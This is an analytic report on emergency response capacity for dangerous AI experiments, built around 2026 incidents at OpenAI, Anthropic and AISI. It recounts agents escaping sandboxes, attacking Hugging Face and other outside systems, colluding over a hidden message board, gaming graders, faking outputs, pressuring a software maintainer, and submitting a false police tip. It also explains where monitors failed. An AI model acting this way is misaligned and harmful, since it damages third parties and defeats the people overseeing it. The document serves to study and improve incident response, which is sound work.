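# Requiring standing emergency response capacity before running dangerous AI experiments

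## What standing emergency response means and which AI experiments it concerns

AI developers run experiments that can do harm while they are still running. A company may train a model to work alone on a computer, or test whether it can break into other people's systems, months before releasing it, and some of these models are never released. A standing response capacity consists of on-duty responders, the authority to stop the experiment, tools that can stop it, and contacts outside the company, all in place before the experiment begins in case it goes wrong. A start condition would also require the developer to show that this capacity is in place before the experiment could begin.

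Whether a dangerous AI experiment should wait until emergency response capacity is in place became a practical question in July 2026. Models that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) described the episode as a "warning shot" and called for safeguards that work as fast as the AI agents. That leaves open how much of the response should come from people on duty, how much should come from automated systems, and whether either must be in place before an experiment starts.

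### Three kinds of experiment

A training run adjusts the internal numbers of a model until it performs better. In reinforcement learning, a common form of training, the model attempts tasks by itself, a grader scores the attempts, and the adjustment makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The tasks are often routine office work. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes a task from May 2026 in which an agent (a model that acts over many steps with software tools) had to complete a spreadsheet that referred to files on Google Drive. The agent couldn't fetch the files because it had no internet access, so, without being asked to attack anything, it tried to trick an internal server into making the outside request for it. A training run is high-risk when the model has enough ability and tools for such an attempt to succeed. There is no settled threshold for this. *Strengthening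 Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research institute RAND, found no consensus on which abilities could lead to a loss of control.

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something seriously harmful. ExploitGym, the evaluation at the centre of the July incident, consists of 898 tasks in which the model has to exploit a flaw in a piece of software and bring back a hidden answer, the "flag". For 198 of these tasks, no OpenAI model had produced a correct answer before the incident. Other evaluations concern biology. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers whether the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known weapon. A hacking evaluation gives the model a working computer, which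 it can use to act while the test runs. When an evaluation asks only for written answers, the model has nothing to act with, and the danger lies in what a person might later do with the text.

In an agentic trial, a model acts over many steps with tools such as a command line or a browser. OpenAI's research environment gave its agents both, along with Python and a way to install more software. Anthropic runs such trials to see, for example, whether its models will carry out malicious coding jobs or conduct an influence campaign on their own. The categories overlap a good deal. ExploitGym is both an evaluation and an agentic trial, and the agent with the spreadsheet was in training. Whether an experiment needs responders on duty therefore depends less on its label than on whether the model can reach real computers and what restrains it when it does.

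AI models can be dangerous before they are released. The model responsible for most of the Hugging Face intrusion was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, and it ran without the filters, standing instructions and automatic review that OpenAI uses in its products. Anthropic reported a much milder case from external testing, in which Mythos 5.1 used a flaw in its test environment to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity.

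### Sandboxes and safeguards-off testing

The usual protection during an experiment is a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep a model's actions from affecting other systems. OpenAI's sandboxes are virtual computers in the cloud that run the model's commands and restrict what the code can access. Complete isolation is rare because it makes many tasks impossible. Agents need software packages, and some need to look things up. OpenAI's sandboxes got their packages from an internal server that could reach the internet, and the rules varied by workload. Any such connection is a possible way out of the sandbox, as the package server turned out to be.

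Safeguards-off testing means running a model without the filters and monitors that ship with the released product. The filters, which developers call classifiers, are separate programs that block dangerous requests or answers, and the model also learns in training to refuse. If a model scores low with these safeguards in place, the tester cannot tell whether it lacks the ability or was stopped from showing it. Only a lack of ability is reassuring, because users find wordings that get round a refusal, and a thief with a copy of the model could retrain it until it no longer refuses.

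The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, whose safety chapter appears in *AI Act Documents*, turns this reasoning into a commitment for the companies that sign it. Signatories must give their evaluators access to the model version with the fewest safety measures, a "helpful-only" model if one exists. They must also provide the staff and money to look for refusals that would make the estimate of the dangerous ability too low. The evaluators must be at least as good at drawing out that ability as the likely misusers would be. Signatories must also consider how this access affects the model's security and protect the evaluation accordingly.

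OpenAI also uses the results to decide which safeguards a product needs. Readers need to know which version produced the results, so *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, calls for developers who test misuse on an unprotected version to label it as such and report its results beside those of the protected version.

Turning off safeguards for a test also turns off some that don't affect the measurement. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that its coding product's software and standing instructions could cut a model's tendency to attack systems outside the task to less than one percent of its level under the lighter, generic instructions OpenAI uses to test research models. Testers may have to remove some of that restraint to see the model's full ability. But that justifies removing only the safeguards that change what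 the model does. A monitor that alerts a person doesn't affect the score until somebody acts on the alert, so testers can keep it on throughout. Testing without safeguards is a reason to have more people on watch, since they replace part of the protection that testers have removed.

### The stages of incident response

The terms for what happens after an alert come from computer security. NIST, the US standards agency, sets out its current guidance in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025). The previous edition described incident response as a cycle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. That model suited a time when incidents were fairly rare and most were over within a day or two. Under the new edition, preparation is a permanent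 part of managing risk, organisations should share lessons as soon as they have them, and only detecting, responding and recovering count as the response itself.

Emergency response for an AI experiment usually starts with preparation, which means naming the responders, writing down who may stop what, and rehearsing. A readiness drill is a rehearsal in which responders must find and halt a staged incident within a set time. Detection is the discovery that something is wrong, and the time to detect runs from the first harmful act to that discovery. In triage, responders decide whether the alert is real, how bad the problem is, and how fast someone must act. Containment keeps the harm from spreading, for instance by pausing the run, cutting its network connection and cancelling passwords that the model has obtained. Recovery brings the affected systems back and, in a laboratory, includes the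 decision to resume the experiment. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) adds a step before recovery, removing the cause, because lifting containment too early only restores the situation that led to the incident. The last stage is learning, which should also cover near misses, where serious harm could have happened but did not.

Two of these stages, triage and containment, are different when the intruder is the organisation's own experiment. Triage is harder because a program that probes one machine after another would be alarming on an office network, but in a hacking evaluation the model may be doing what the test asks of it. Containment should be easier because the developer controls the computers on which the attacker runs and can switch them off, which the victim of an outside attack cannot do. But researchers also have a motive to let the run continue that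 an office lacks, since strange behaviour gives them data. Security teams face a similar dilemma, which Nelson and colleagues describe as a choice between restoring service quickly and watching the attacker for longer. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026), a set of slides from the investment firm In-Q-Tel, lists "surveillance vs. interdiction" among nine topics that a response policy should settle in advance.

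Brennen adds that finding out why an AI system misbehaved can take weeks, so before deployment its owner needs a short-term containment plan to cover that time. The same reasoning applies at least as strongly to experiments, which come before deployment. However, ready-made plans are scarce. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, existing models of incident response do not fit the particular risks of the most advanced AI, and addressing those risks would require purpose-built playbooks, exercises and automatic containment tools.

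### The four parts of a standing capacity

A standing emergency response capacity consists of a way to detect emergencies, the authority to act on them, the means to stop an experiment, and contacts outside the organization. A developer with only one of these has little capacity to respond.

Detection requires monitors that raise alerts and a responder, a named person on duty who must act on each alert. Escalation triggers are defined events, such as an agent getting past a network barrier, that must be reported to a responder or a more senior decision-maker. These triggers naturally belong in a company's frontier safety framework, its published policy on severe risks from its most capable models. Somani and colleagues found in 2025 that these frameworks had no consistent approach to escalation, and that there was no clear threshold at which a loss of control should set off an emergency response.

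Stop authority is the recognised right to halt an experiment without permission from those who run it. NIST's guidance recommends that organisations' policies state which roles may disconnect or shut down equipment, and give everyone involved the authority their part in the response requires. It also notes that senior leaders may keep the decision on high-impact steps, such as shutting down a critical service. Halting a large, expensive training run could count as such a step, and a responder on duty at night would then need a senior leader's approval to stop it.

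The means of stopping are the commands and switches that carry out the decision to stop. They determine how long it takes to halt the activity once a problem is discovered. An evaluation may run as hundreds of separate copies, and a responder who cannot find them all cannot stop it. After the incident, OpenAI began to develop tools that identify and halt evaluations across the company by type of workload, agent or task. Gruetzemacher recommends circuit-breakers, which are installed beforehand and can work without a human decision, like trading halts on a stock exchange or the emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor. He reserves these for accidents, and wants people to authorise graduated measures one by one when a system is deliberately trying to escape control. His subject is catastrophe, up to the shutdown of national infrastructure, but he also foresees circuit-breakers for a single organisation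 or facility, which is the level that matters for an experiment.

Outside contacts are people whom a developer may need to reach in an emergency, or who may need to reach the developer. The measures in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) include experts the company has vetted in advance and computing providers that can cut a runaway model off from its hardware. The victim of an attack may be the first to notice it, and Nelson and colleagues recommend a working channel for strangers to report that one of the organisation's machines is attacking them.

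The same guidance allows incident handlers to be on staff, on contract or "available when needed", for instance from a business partner or the police. Staff and contractors can both fill a duty roster. People who come only when called are valuable, but they belong among the outside contacts, because someone else has to be awake to call them.

### Three distinctions

A standing emergency response leaves less to decide after an alert than an improvised one does. On June 27, 2026, about two weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, on-call staff at OpenAI looked into suspicious activity and judged that the evaluation behind it could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI has since added a rule that it expects a team to pause an activity if the team receives a severe alert and cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is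 false. The agents' speed makes such rules more valuable. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reported that the agents in the July incident needed less than four hours to develop a method of cheating that worked across the whole evaluation. A team that must first find out who owns the run and whether it may intervene can use up much of that time.

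Prevention, such as a stronger sandbox, keeps an incident from starting. Response limits an incident that has started, for example by having someone switch the sandbox off. Gruetzemacher observes that the literature on losing control of AI deals almost entirely with prevention. Sandboxing, a common form of prevention, may be becoming less reliable. Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, told the news site Axios that securing test environments is a "losing battle" if nothing else changes, since the agents will be much more capable in six months. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, she proposed producing models with no motive to cheat, which is also prevention. Her remark indirectly supports having a response capacity, because it gives reason to doubt that sandboxes will hold. Response also has limits. Somani and colleagues warn that containment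 may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices. Responders also cannot recall a file that has already been copied to outside systems.

A start condition must be met before an experiment may begin, whereas an after-the-fact commitment applies once something has happened. Biosafety rules and clinical trials both include start conditions. The EU code mostly works differently. Signatories must maintain a security team that watches for alerts and handles breaches, but this general duty is not tied to the start of any particular run. The code's precise deadlines are for reporting. Under the text in *AI Act Documents*, a company must tell the authorities about a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model within five days of learning that the model was involved. A developer with nobody on watch could therefore miss an attack for a month and still report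 it on time.

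## How responders performed when AI tests went wrong in 2026

In the summer and autumn of 2026, three organisations disclosed that AI models in their tests had acted against real people or systems outside the test. They were OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. Anthropic reported one group of cases from hacking evaluations and a milder group from other work. All three organisations published dates, and OpenAI also gave times to the minute. These records show roughly how long people took to notice the problem, stop it and warn those affected. In most cases, however, the only source is the organisation whose test went wrong.

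### OpenAI's missed chances before the break-in

OpenAI had signs of trouble more than six weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face. In May, agents in training runs began leaving notes for one another on OpenAI's internal package server. By May 26, agents were also using a flaw in that server to reach the internet. Around the same time, according to OpenAI, an internal team saw an agent using this improvised message board, as well as instances of disallowed internet access. OpenAI lists no action that followed, and it does not identify the team or say whether anyone told the responders.

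On June 26, agents working on ExploitGym tasks gained administrator rights over the package server. The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alert because something inside the research network was probing one machine after another. Responders traced the probing to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the server as a message board and to reach other machines. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that the run did not need to stop.

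Triage is hard in a hacking evaluation, but the responders had evidence that the agents were communicating with one another, which OpenAI had meant to prevent. OpenAI has not explained the reasoning behind the advice. The responders also missed the administrator takeover, and the agents kept their access for another eight days.

Staff took a second look at the server only after the agents used it so heavily that it failed late on July 4. While restoring it on July 5, they noticed unusual activity and opened a security incident. This time they found an unauthorised account and add-ons that let agents run their own commands on the server. They took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. They had a rebuilt server running about five and a half hours after opening the incident. OpenAI told JFrog, which makes the server software, about the flaw on July 6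 and resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7. Agents were back on the internet by 00:06 on July 8 (all times are UTC).

The repair was fast and closed the hole that the agents had used in June, but it did not address the agents' behaviour, which was just as much of a problem. The research model behind most of the later attack had trained while the message board and the internet route were available, and its agents soon found another flaw and another way to leave notes. Responders had identified the message board on June 27, but OpenAI reports that the leaders responsible for incident response were not yet aware of it or of what the communication between agents meant. Whoever approved the restart may well not have known the one fact that distinguished this incident from an ordinary server compromise.

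### The break-in and the halt

OpenAI's responders did not notice the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. Agents first extracted confidential settings from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 on July 11, and first ran a command on one at 16:07. They went from running code on a single machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. Hugging Face cut them off on July 13. The attack had already shrunk by then, because many of the agents had stopped running at about the same time, around the start of July 12. Greenblatt, who studied the agents' behaviour with two METR staff members, could not establish why.

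Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

An alert about a different group of agents led OpenAI to discover what had happened. On July 19 that group was attacking OpenAI's internal systems, and at 12:03 the monitoring tool flagged unusual activity by accounts connected with the package server. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes later. In the meantime the agents had gone through 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors, and taken control of an underlying machine. One agent finished its assigned hacking task at 17:34, three minutes before the halt began.

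Responders worked through the night, and in the first hours of July 20 they disabled 311 file stores that the agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. They also found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company, which had already replaced two of them after an intrusion into its own systems. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's package server during its investigation. Within a day of the alert, the two companies had combined their evidence. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on July 21.

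Shutting down the models took longer than stopping the evaluation. By July 23, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the family of research models. On July 25, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model and its derivatives. On July 29, it found another checkpoint, a saved copy of a model from that family, still in occasional use and shut it down, ten days after the alert.

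### What METR and Redwood could check

OpenAI brought in outside investigators to study how the agents had behaved. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, worked with Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits between July 29 and August 16. They had seven agreed questions about which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what the agents did and why, whether they cooperated or hid their actions, and whether the evaluation itself contributed.

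Their findings show that the responders had missed a large problem. Greenblatt reported that roughly 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files over the main message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 percent joined quickly. The attack was largely a search for clues about how the automatic grader worked. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, so they were trying to fool the grader.

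The agreed scope excluded OpenAI's response, so the investigators did not assess its safeguards, its own investigation or its planned remedies. They covered June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the transcripts they read (logs of what a model did and wrote during a run) dated from July 7 or later. They therefore did not examine the advice of June 27 or the halt of July 19. They also did not see OpenAI's technical report before it was published. OpenAI says that outside advisers it engaged, including the security firm CrowdStrike, validated key findings, but it does not specify which. The evidence for the timing of the response therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI, though Hugging Face's account and the transcripts both support July 13 as the end of the attack.

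Within their scope, the investigators had good access. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts with the models' reasoning intact, which they estimated covered slightly over 90 percent of what the agents did on the message board. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, but the investigators said that, except where noted, none of the removed information was important to their conclusions. They also admitted that they made some judgement calls in drafting partly because they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in.

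The volume of material was a harder limit. The investigators had to give much of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. These agents made mistakes that no one caught for some time, and the investigators could not rule out that the model had misled them. They also could not question the main research model, which OpenAI had locked away.

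The records had problems too. At least 96 transcripts contained outputs that an agent had faked, all apparently as small trials of the technique. OpenAI states that none of the manipulation attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different logs. Greenblatt noted that the agents probably had enough access to edit or delete messages on the board by July 19, a day before OpenAI made the copy he worked from, though he thought significant tampering was unlikely. Still, stopping agents late gives them more chances to spoil the evidence, apart from any harm to the victim.

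### AISI's halt within an hour

Nine days after the alert at OpenAI, AISI's staff faced a similar decision and made it much faster. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute was comparing two cyber ranges, simulated networks for hacking exercises, by running seven models on them 122 times. It had deliberately left internet access open and had switched off the developers' filters. Between July 25 and July 28, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure the project's maintainer into approving it.

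On the morning of July 28, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. The team running the evaluation began reading the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious code. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had ended all the runs and isolated the machines involved. It also disabled internal access to the most capable models. AISI acted before it knew how many runs had gone wrong, since the full review of the 122 runs took hours and days more. On June 27, by contrast, OpenAI's on-call staff had let a run continue without finding out how far the agents had got.

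AISI had an easier job than OpenAI. It had 122 runs to deal with, while OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. The agents in AISI's runs had not tried to break into its own systems, and a fake contributor pushing code on a real project is hard to mistake for part of the exercise.

AISI was weaker at noticing the problem. The behaviour went on for up to three days, and the alert came from general security monitoring because nobody had built a monitor to watch the evaluation live. The agent was using Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub, the platform that hosts the software project. If it had used ordinary connections, AISI might have noticed later or not at all. A human maintainer kept the code out of the project by refusing it.

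Awkwardly for AISI, the first of these actions came four days after OpenAI publicly disclosed its own incident. AISI admits that it had accepted the risk of open internet access for earlier, weaker models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. It told GitHub what had happened sometime before publishing its account on August 4.

### Anthropic's search through old runs

Anthropic had no alert to respond to and went looking for incidents because of OpenAI's disclosure, according to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026). On Thursday, July 23, its staff began to review old transcripts, found some in which Claude might have reached the internet, and stopped all cyber evaluations the same day. By Friday they had identified three incidents in 141,006 runs. On Monday, July 27, they notified Irregular, the partner whose test environments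 Claude had been using, and the three organisations whose systems Claude had entered.

The response was quick once somebody looked, but the earliest incidents dated from April. The two organisations Anthropic reached had not noticed anything, and on July 30 it was still trying to reach the third. In all three incidents, Claude's instructions said it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, which neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew until the review.

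A responder watching these runs would probably have had time to act. Anthropic later said each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. In one of them, Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped software package on a public registry. The registry's own security systems removed it after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already installed it. A response as fast as AISI's might not have prevented those installations if it had started only when the package appeared. But the preparations took longer. The model put a good deal of effort into getting an email address and an account, and a monitor could have caught it at that stage.

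In most cases Anthropic had nobody watching. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, concedes that the company's monitoring work had overlooked evaluations, especially third-party ones. Anthropic watched some high-risk evaluations live but generally ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. Only a handful of more than a hundred thousand runs went wrong, so a sample could easily include none of them.

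The July review also had gaps. The AI agents it relied on to search the transcripts missed another set of runs with internet access. Staff found these runs in August while assembling material for METR, and discovered a fourth incident, from January 2026. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into third-party systems after being unable to abort its task. The run might have ended harmlessly if the model had had a working way to stop.

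Anthropic disclosed the January incident on September 9, along with the results of a much wider search. It had scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. That is fairly reassuring about Anthropic's own records, though an AI model again did most of the reading. The office of Rep. Casar, a Democrat in the US Congress, had already complained in a follow-up letter that Anthropic had not fully explained which period, models and types of evaluation its July figure of 141,006 runs covered.

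Anthropic also had to correct its first account. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models, mainly because Claude had repeatedly written that it believed it was in a simulation. By September the company had concluded that Claude's reasoning was biased towards that belief and that it should not have made such strong claims. It had also reported in July that Claude Opus 4.7 had gained access to several hundred rows of a real company's data, and in September it added that the model had deleted records. Notices that go out within days, as Anthropic's did, will often need a second notice to correct them, but that is hardly a reason to delay the first.

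### A false tip to the police

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported milder behaviour that did not involve breaking out of a test. For example, Claude submitted sensitive forms on real websites and got round a restriction to reach data behind a fee. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency involved, briefed the White House and judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

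The case with the clearest dates is a false tip about a murder. On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carrying them out, according to *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026). One page was a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the model filled in the form as if it might have information. Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026) reported that a filter discarded the tip as spam before it reached detectives.

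Anthropic took more than two months to discover what had happened, according to Mitchell's *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), which relies on other news reports for this. Anthropic informed the police on October 7 (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026), 81 days after the tip.

Neither of Anthropic's earlier measures would have helped much here. The July halt applied to cyber evaluations, but this exercise involved using web pages. The search of 481 million transcripts looked for signs that a model had reached the internet, which the model in this exercise was supposed to do. To catch the tip, someone would have had to decide beforehand that submitting a form on a real site should trigger escalation. Anthropic has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic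 Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*).

### The response times compared

In the table, the time to stop and the time to notify both start at discovery. OpenAI has three rows because its responders dealt with three separate problems.

| Incident | Time to detect | Time to stop | Time to notify |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: takeover of the package server, June 26 | Alert within 28 hours; takeover itself found after 9 days | 8 days from the alert | Software maker told 9 days after the alert |
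| OpenAI: Hugging Face break-in, July 11 | 9 days | Hugging Face had ended it a week before OpenAI knew | Same day |
| OpenAI: attack on its own systems, July 19 | Unknown | 5 hours 34 minutes until the first runs were being halted; 10 days until the last known model copy was off | No outside victim reported |
| AISI: actions on the live internet, from July 25 | Up to 3 days | Within 1 hour | Unknown; at most 7 days for GitHub |
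| Anthropic: three intrusions, earliest in April | About 12 to 16 weeks for the earliest; unknown for the others | Runs already over | 3 days; one victim still not reached after 6 |
| Anthropic: intrusion in January | 6 to 8 months | Run already over | Unknown |
| Anthropic: false police tip, July 18 | More than 2 months | Unknown | Unknown; at most 19 days |

Once responders recognised the problem and decided to act, they began to halt the runs within hours. The long delays came before that, when nobody had noticed the problem or someone had noticed it and let the run continue.

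### Which part of the capacity failed

OpenAI's first failure was the decision not to stop the evaluation. The monitoring tool worked on June 27, and the people on duty connected the alert with the right evaluation. It is less clear whether they lacked the authority to stop it or had the authority and saw no need. OpenAI writes that they "advised" against stopping, which suggests that the decision may have belonged to someone else. The remedy depends on which it was, because more authority does not help a responder who thinks that nothing is wrong. Later, responders did not pass on what they knew about the message board before the restart, and in July they lacked a quick way to find and halt everything that used the models.

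Detection was the weak part at both AISI and Anthropic. AISI's security team responded well, but AISI had no monitor made for the evaluation. In the hacking cases, Anthropic mostly lacked live monitoring and relied on a partner's environment that neither Anthropic nor the partner had checked well enough. In the police tip case, Anthropic had apparently not defined the act as something to watch for. Anthropic never used its ability to stop a run in progress, so these cases are no evidence that stopping one would have worked.

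Detection therefore failed more often than anything else, but in the most damaging case an alert had reached people two weeks beforehand. If the start condition had required only a monitoring tool and responders on duty, OpenAI could probably have met it in June. The condition would also have needed to specify what responders must do when agents leave their sandboxes or start talking to each other.

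Outsiders did much of the containment. Hugging Face cut off OpenAI's agents, a software project's maintainer rejected the malicious code from AISI's test, a package registry removed Claude's malware, and a police spam filter caught the false tip. None of these outsiders had agreed to safeguard someone else's experiment. Relying on them is unfair and also unreliable, since two of the organisations that Claude broke into did not notice.

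Agents misbehaved in 10 of AISI's 122 runs, or about 8 percent, while the three intrusions that Anthropic found in July involved six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and used a hard task whose instructions were sometimes wrong. Anthropic was searching a much broader set of evaluations, most of which it had meant to keep offline. The tests were too different for these figures to serve as failure rates or to show much about which organisation's precautions were better.

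The cases are also a skewed sample, because they became public only after somebody discovered and chose to report them. A run that a responder stopped in the first five minutes would rarely make the news, so the number of such successes is unknown. The sample leaves out other failures too. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that a Meta model hacked a real company during a safety test.

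Stopping ExploitGym on June 27 might not have protected Hugging Face. It would have cut short the takeover of the package server, and it might have led someone to take the message board seriously. But OpenAI paused its cyber evaluations in early July, after finding that agents had taken over the server, and the Hugging Face break-in began four days after OpenAI restarted them.

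## Noticing trouble and getting it to a person

A warning is useful only if something records what the agent did, a person or program recognises it as wrong, and the alert reaches a responder who is awake. In 2026, warnings got lost at each step.

### Where warnings come from

Network sensors record which machines connect to which. Host sensors, on the computers that run the experiment, record events such as a program gaining administrator rights. Neither depends on what a model writes about itself. These sensors raised most of the alerts that reached staff in the summer of 2026, including those about OpenAI's agents on June 27 and July 19 and the one about Tor traffic at AISI.

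Sensors are weak at detecting activity that looks permitted. In May, OpenAI's agents built their first message board with login details that the company had given them for fetching software, so they did not need to exploit a flaw. In the logs, this would have looked like authorised users writing files to a server they were supposed to use. In Anthropic's hacking cases, the internet connection had been open all along, so there was no break-out for a sensor to detect.

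OpenAI is adding host sensors and setting a common minimum level of monitoring for its research environments. It is also planting tripwires (decoys that a legitimate task has no reason to touch) and running automated probes to check that its controls still work.

Another kind of monitor is a second AI model that reads the agent's commands along with its reasoning, which current models usually write out before they act. The reasoning can reveal the purpose of an action. This matters a great deal in a hacking evaluation, where an attack on the assigned target and an attack on a stranger may look alike on the network. The agents in the July incident often wrote frankly about what they were doing. In a transcript that Greenblatt quotes, one wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra."

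Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was reading its models' transcripts where it most needed to. OpenAI had concentrated on its staff's use of coding agents and paid less attention to research runs. Anthropic's April *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) described a monitoring system that excluded most evaluations and left reinforcement learning to separate monitors. Models also don't write down everything that influences them, so a transcript with no signs of trouble is only moderate evidence of good behaviour.

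Staff also notice trouble. At Anthropic, people review code that the model has written and check its research results, partly because they know its usual mistakes. When someone finds strange behaviour, they report it on the company's internal chat, and staff then decide how much effort to put into investigating it. This depends on somebody looking and on somebody else taking the report seriously. The OpenAI team that saw agents using the message board in May had noticed the problem six weeks early, but there is no record that anything came of it.

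Complaints from outside work best for released products. Anthropic hears about odd behaviour through feedback buttons, emails and social media. The victim of an unreleased model can complain only after the harm has begun, and usually doesn't know whose model it is, or that the attacker is a model at all. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible.

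### Whether agents raise the alarm themselves

An agent that sees other agents attacking a company is well placed to report it, but in July none did. Greenblatt and his colleagues ran an automated search over about 1,300 transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human to hacking, cheating or other unwanted activity. They found between three and six, none of which alerted anyone. One agent judged the attack malicious and stayed out of it, but did not report it.

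According to the AI agent that analysed these cases, some agents thought reporting was not their task, while others saw no easy way to do it. "We can notify? No user," one of them wrote. The agents also did not look for a way to report. Some treated the message board as the authority to report to. One agent raised a real alarm there after finding a private key in some logs, but its call for urgent containment went to the other agents rather than to a person.

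The lack of a channel is the easier problem to fix. A developer could give every agent a command that stops the run and pages a responder, and tell the agent when to use it. Anthropic now asks its outside testers to do part of this. Before an evaluation starts, they should have the model try to escape the sandbox under close supervision, and tell it to stop and report if it succeeds. No one knows whether agents would use such a channel in the middle of a real task, and the July transcripts are not encouraging.

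Such a command also has to work. In Anthropic's January incident, the model's abort command failed because the test software was misconfigured, and Anthropic counted seven more attempts by the model to give up later in the run. Each was a clear sign that something was wrong, but none reached a person. An alert on failed abort commands would take little work to add and would probably produce few false alarms.

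### Live monitoring and later review

A monitor can check an agent's actions as they happen or read the transcript afterwards. Later review doesn't interrupt the experiment and can work from a sample, but it cannot prevent the harm it finds. Anthropic relied mostly on later review for its evaluations until July. It has since built a live classifier that looks for aggressive probing of the test environment, attempts to escape from it and unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks a flagged action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. The responder can then investigate a stopped run, and a slow decision only delays the research.

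Anthropic now runs its internal cyber evaluations with this classifier. It also uses a similar one in its riskier reinforcement learning, with changes intended to avoid training the model to evade it.

Anthropic tested several monitors on the transcripts of its incidents to find out which would have caught them. The new live monitors caught the behaviour "reliably", though Anthropic gives no rate. It built them after the incidents to catch this type of failure, so the result is weak evidence of how they would handle a new type. The results for three monitors with other purposes are more informative.

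| Model in the incident | Cyber filters from released products | Claude Code's check on risky actions | Later review of transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Over 40% of turns flagged | 66% of actions blocked | About 1% of actions flagged |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Over 40% of turns flagged | 55% of actions blocked | About 50% of actions flagged during the attack |
| Internal research model | Over 40% of turns flagged | 7% of actions blocked | Flagged, but probably only because the model described the harm |

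Later review would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, which Anthropic considers the most worrying of the four. Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor, also a Claude model, relied on these statements and classified the actions as permitted. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and gave the monitor only the instructions, commands and results, it flagged about half of the actions.

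The internal research model's reasoning, by contrast, helped the monitor. The monitor flagged nothing when it saw only the commands and results, and it would probably have missed the incident if the model had not noticed the harm and written about it. Because the reasoning would have hidden one attack and exposed another, there is a good argument for running the monitor both with and without it, at roughly twice the cost. Anthropic says it will soon make its later review harder to mislead, and in the meantime it has added another monitor for incidents of this kind.

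The product filters did well, but they reacted within the first 7,000 tokens (word fragments), probably because the instructions described a hacking exercise. They would do the same in every run of a hacking evaluation, which makes them useless there, so Anthropic does not use them for such tests. A monitor for these tests has to distinguish permitted hacking from hacking outside the exercise, so it needs a description of what the exercise includes. Anthropic now asks outside testers to give their monitors this information, run them continuously, and have them end the run and flag it to a human when the model acts outside the exercise.

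### OpenAI's paging system

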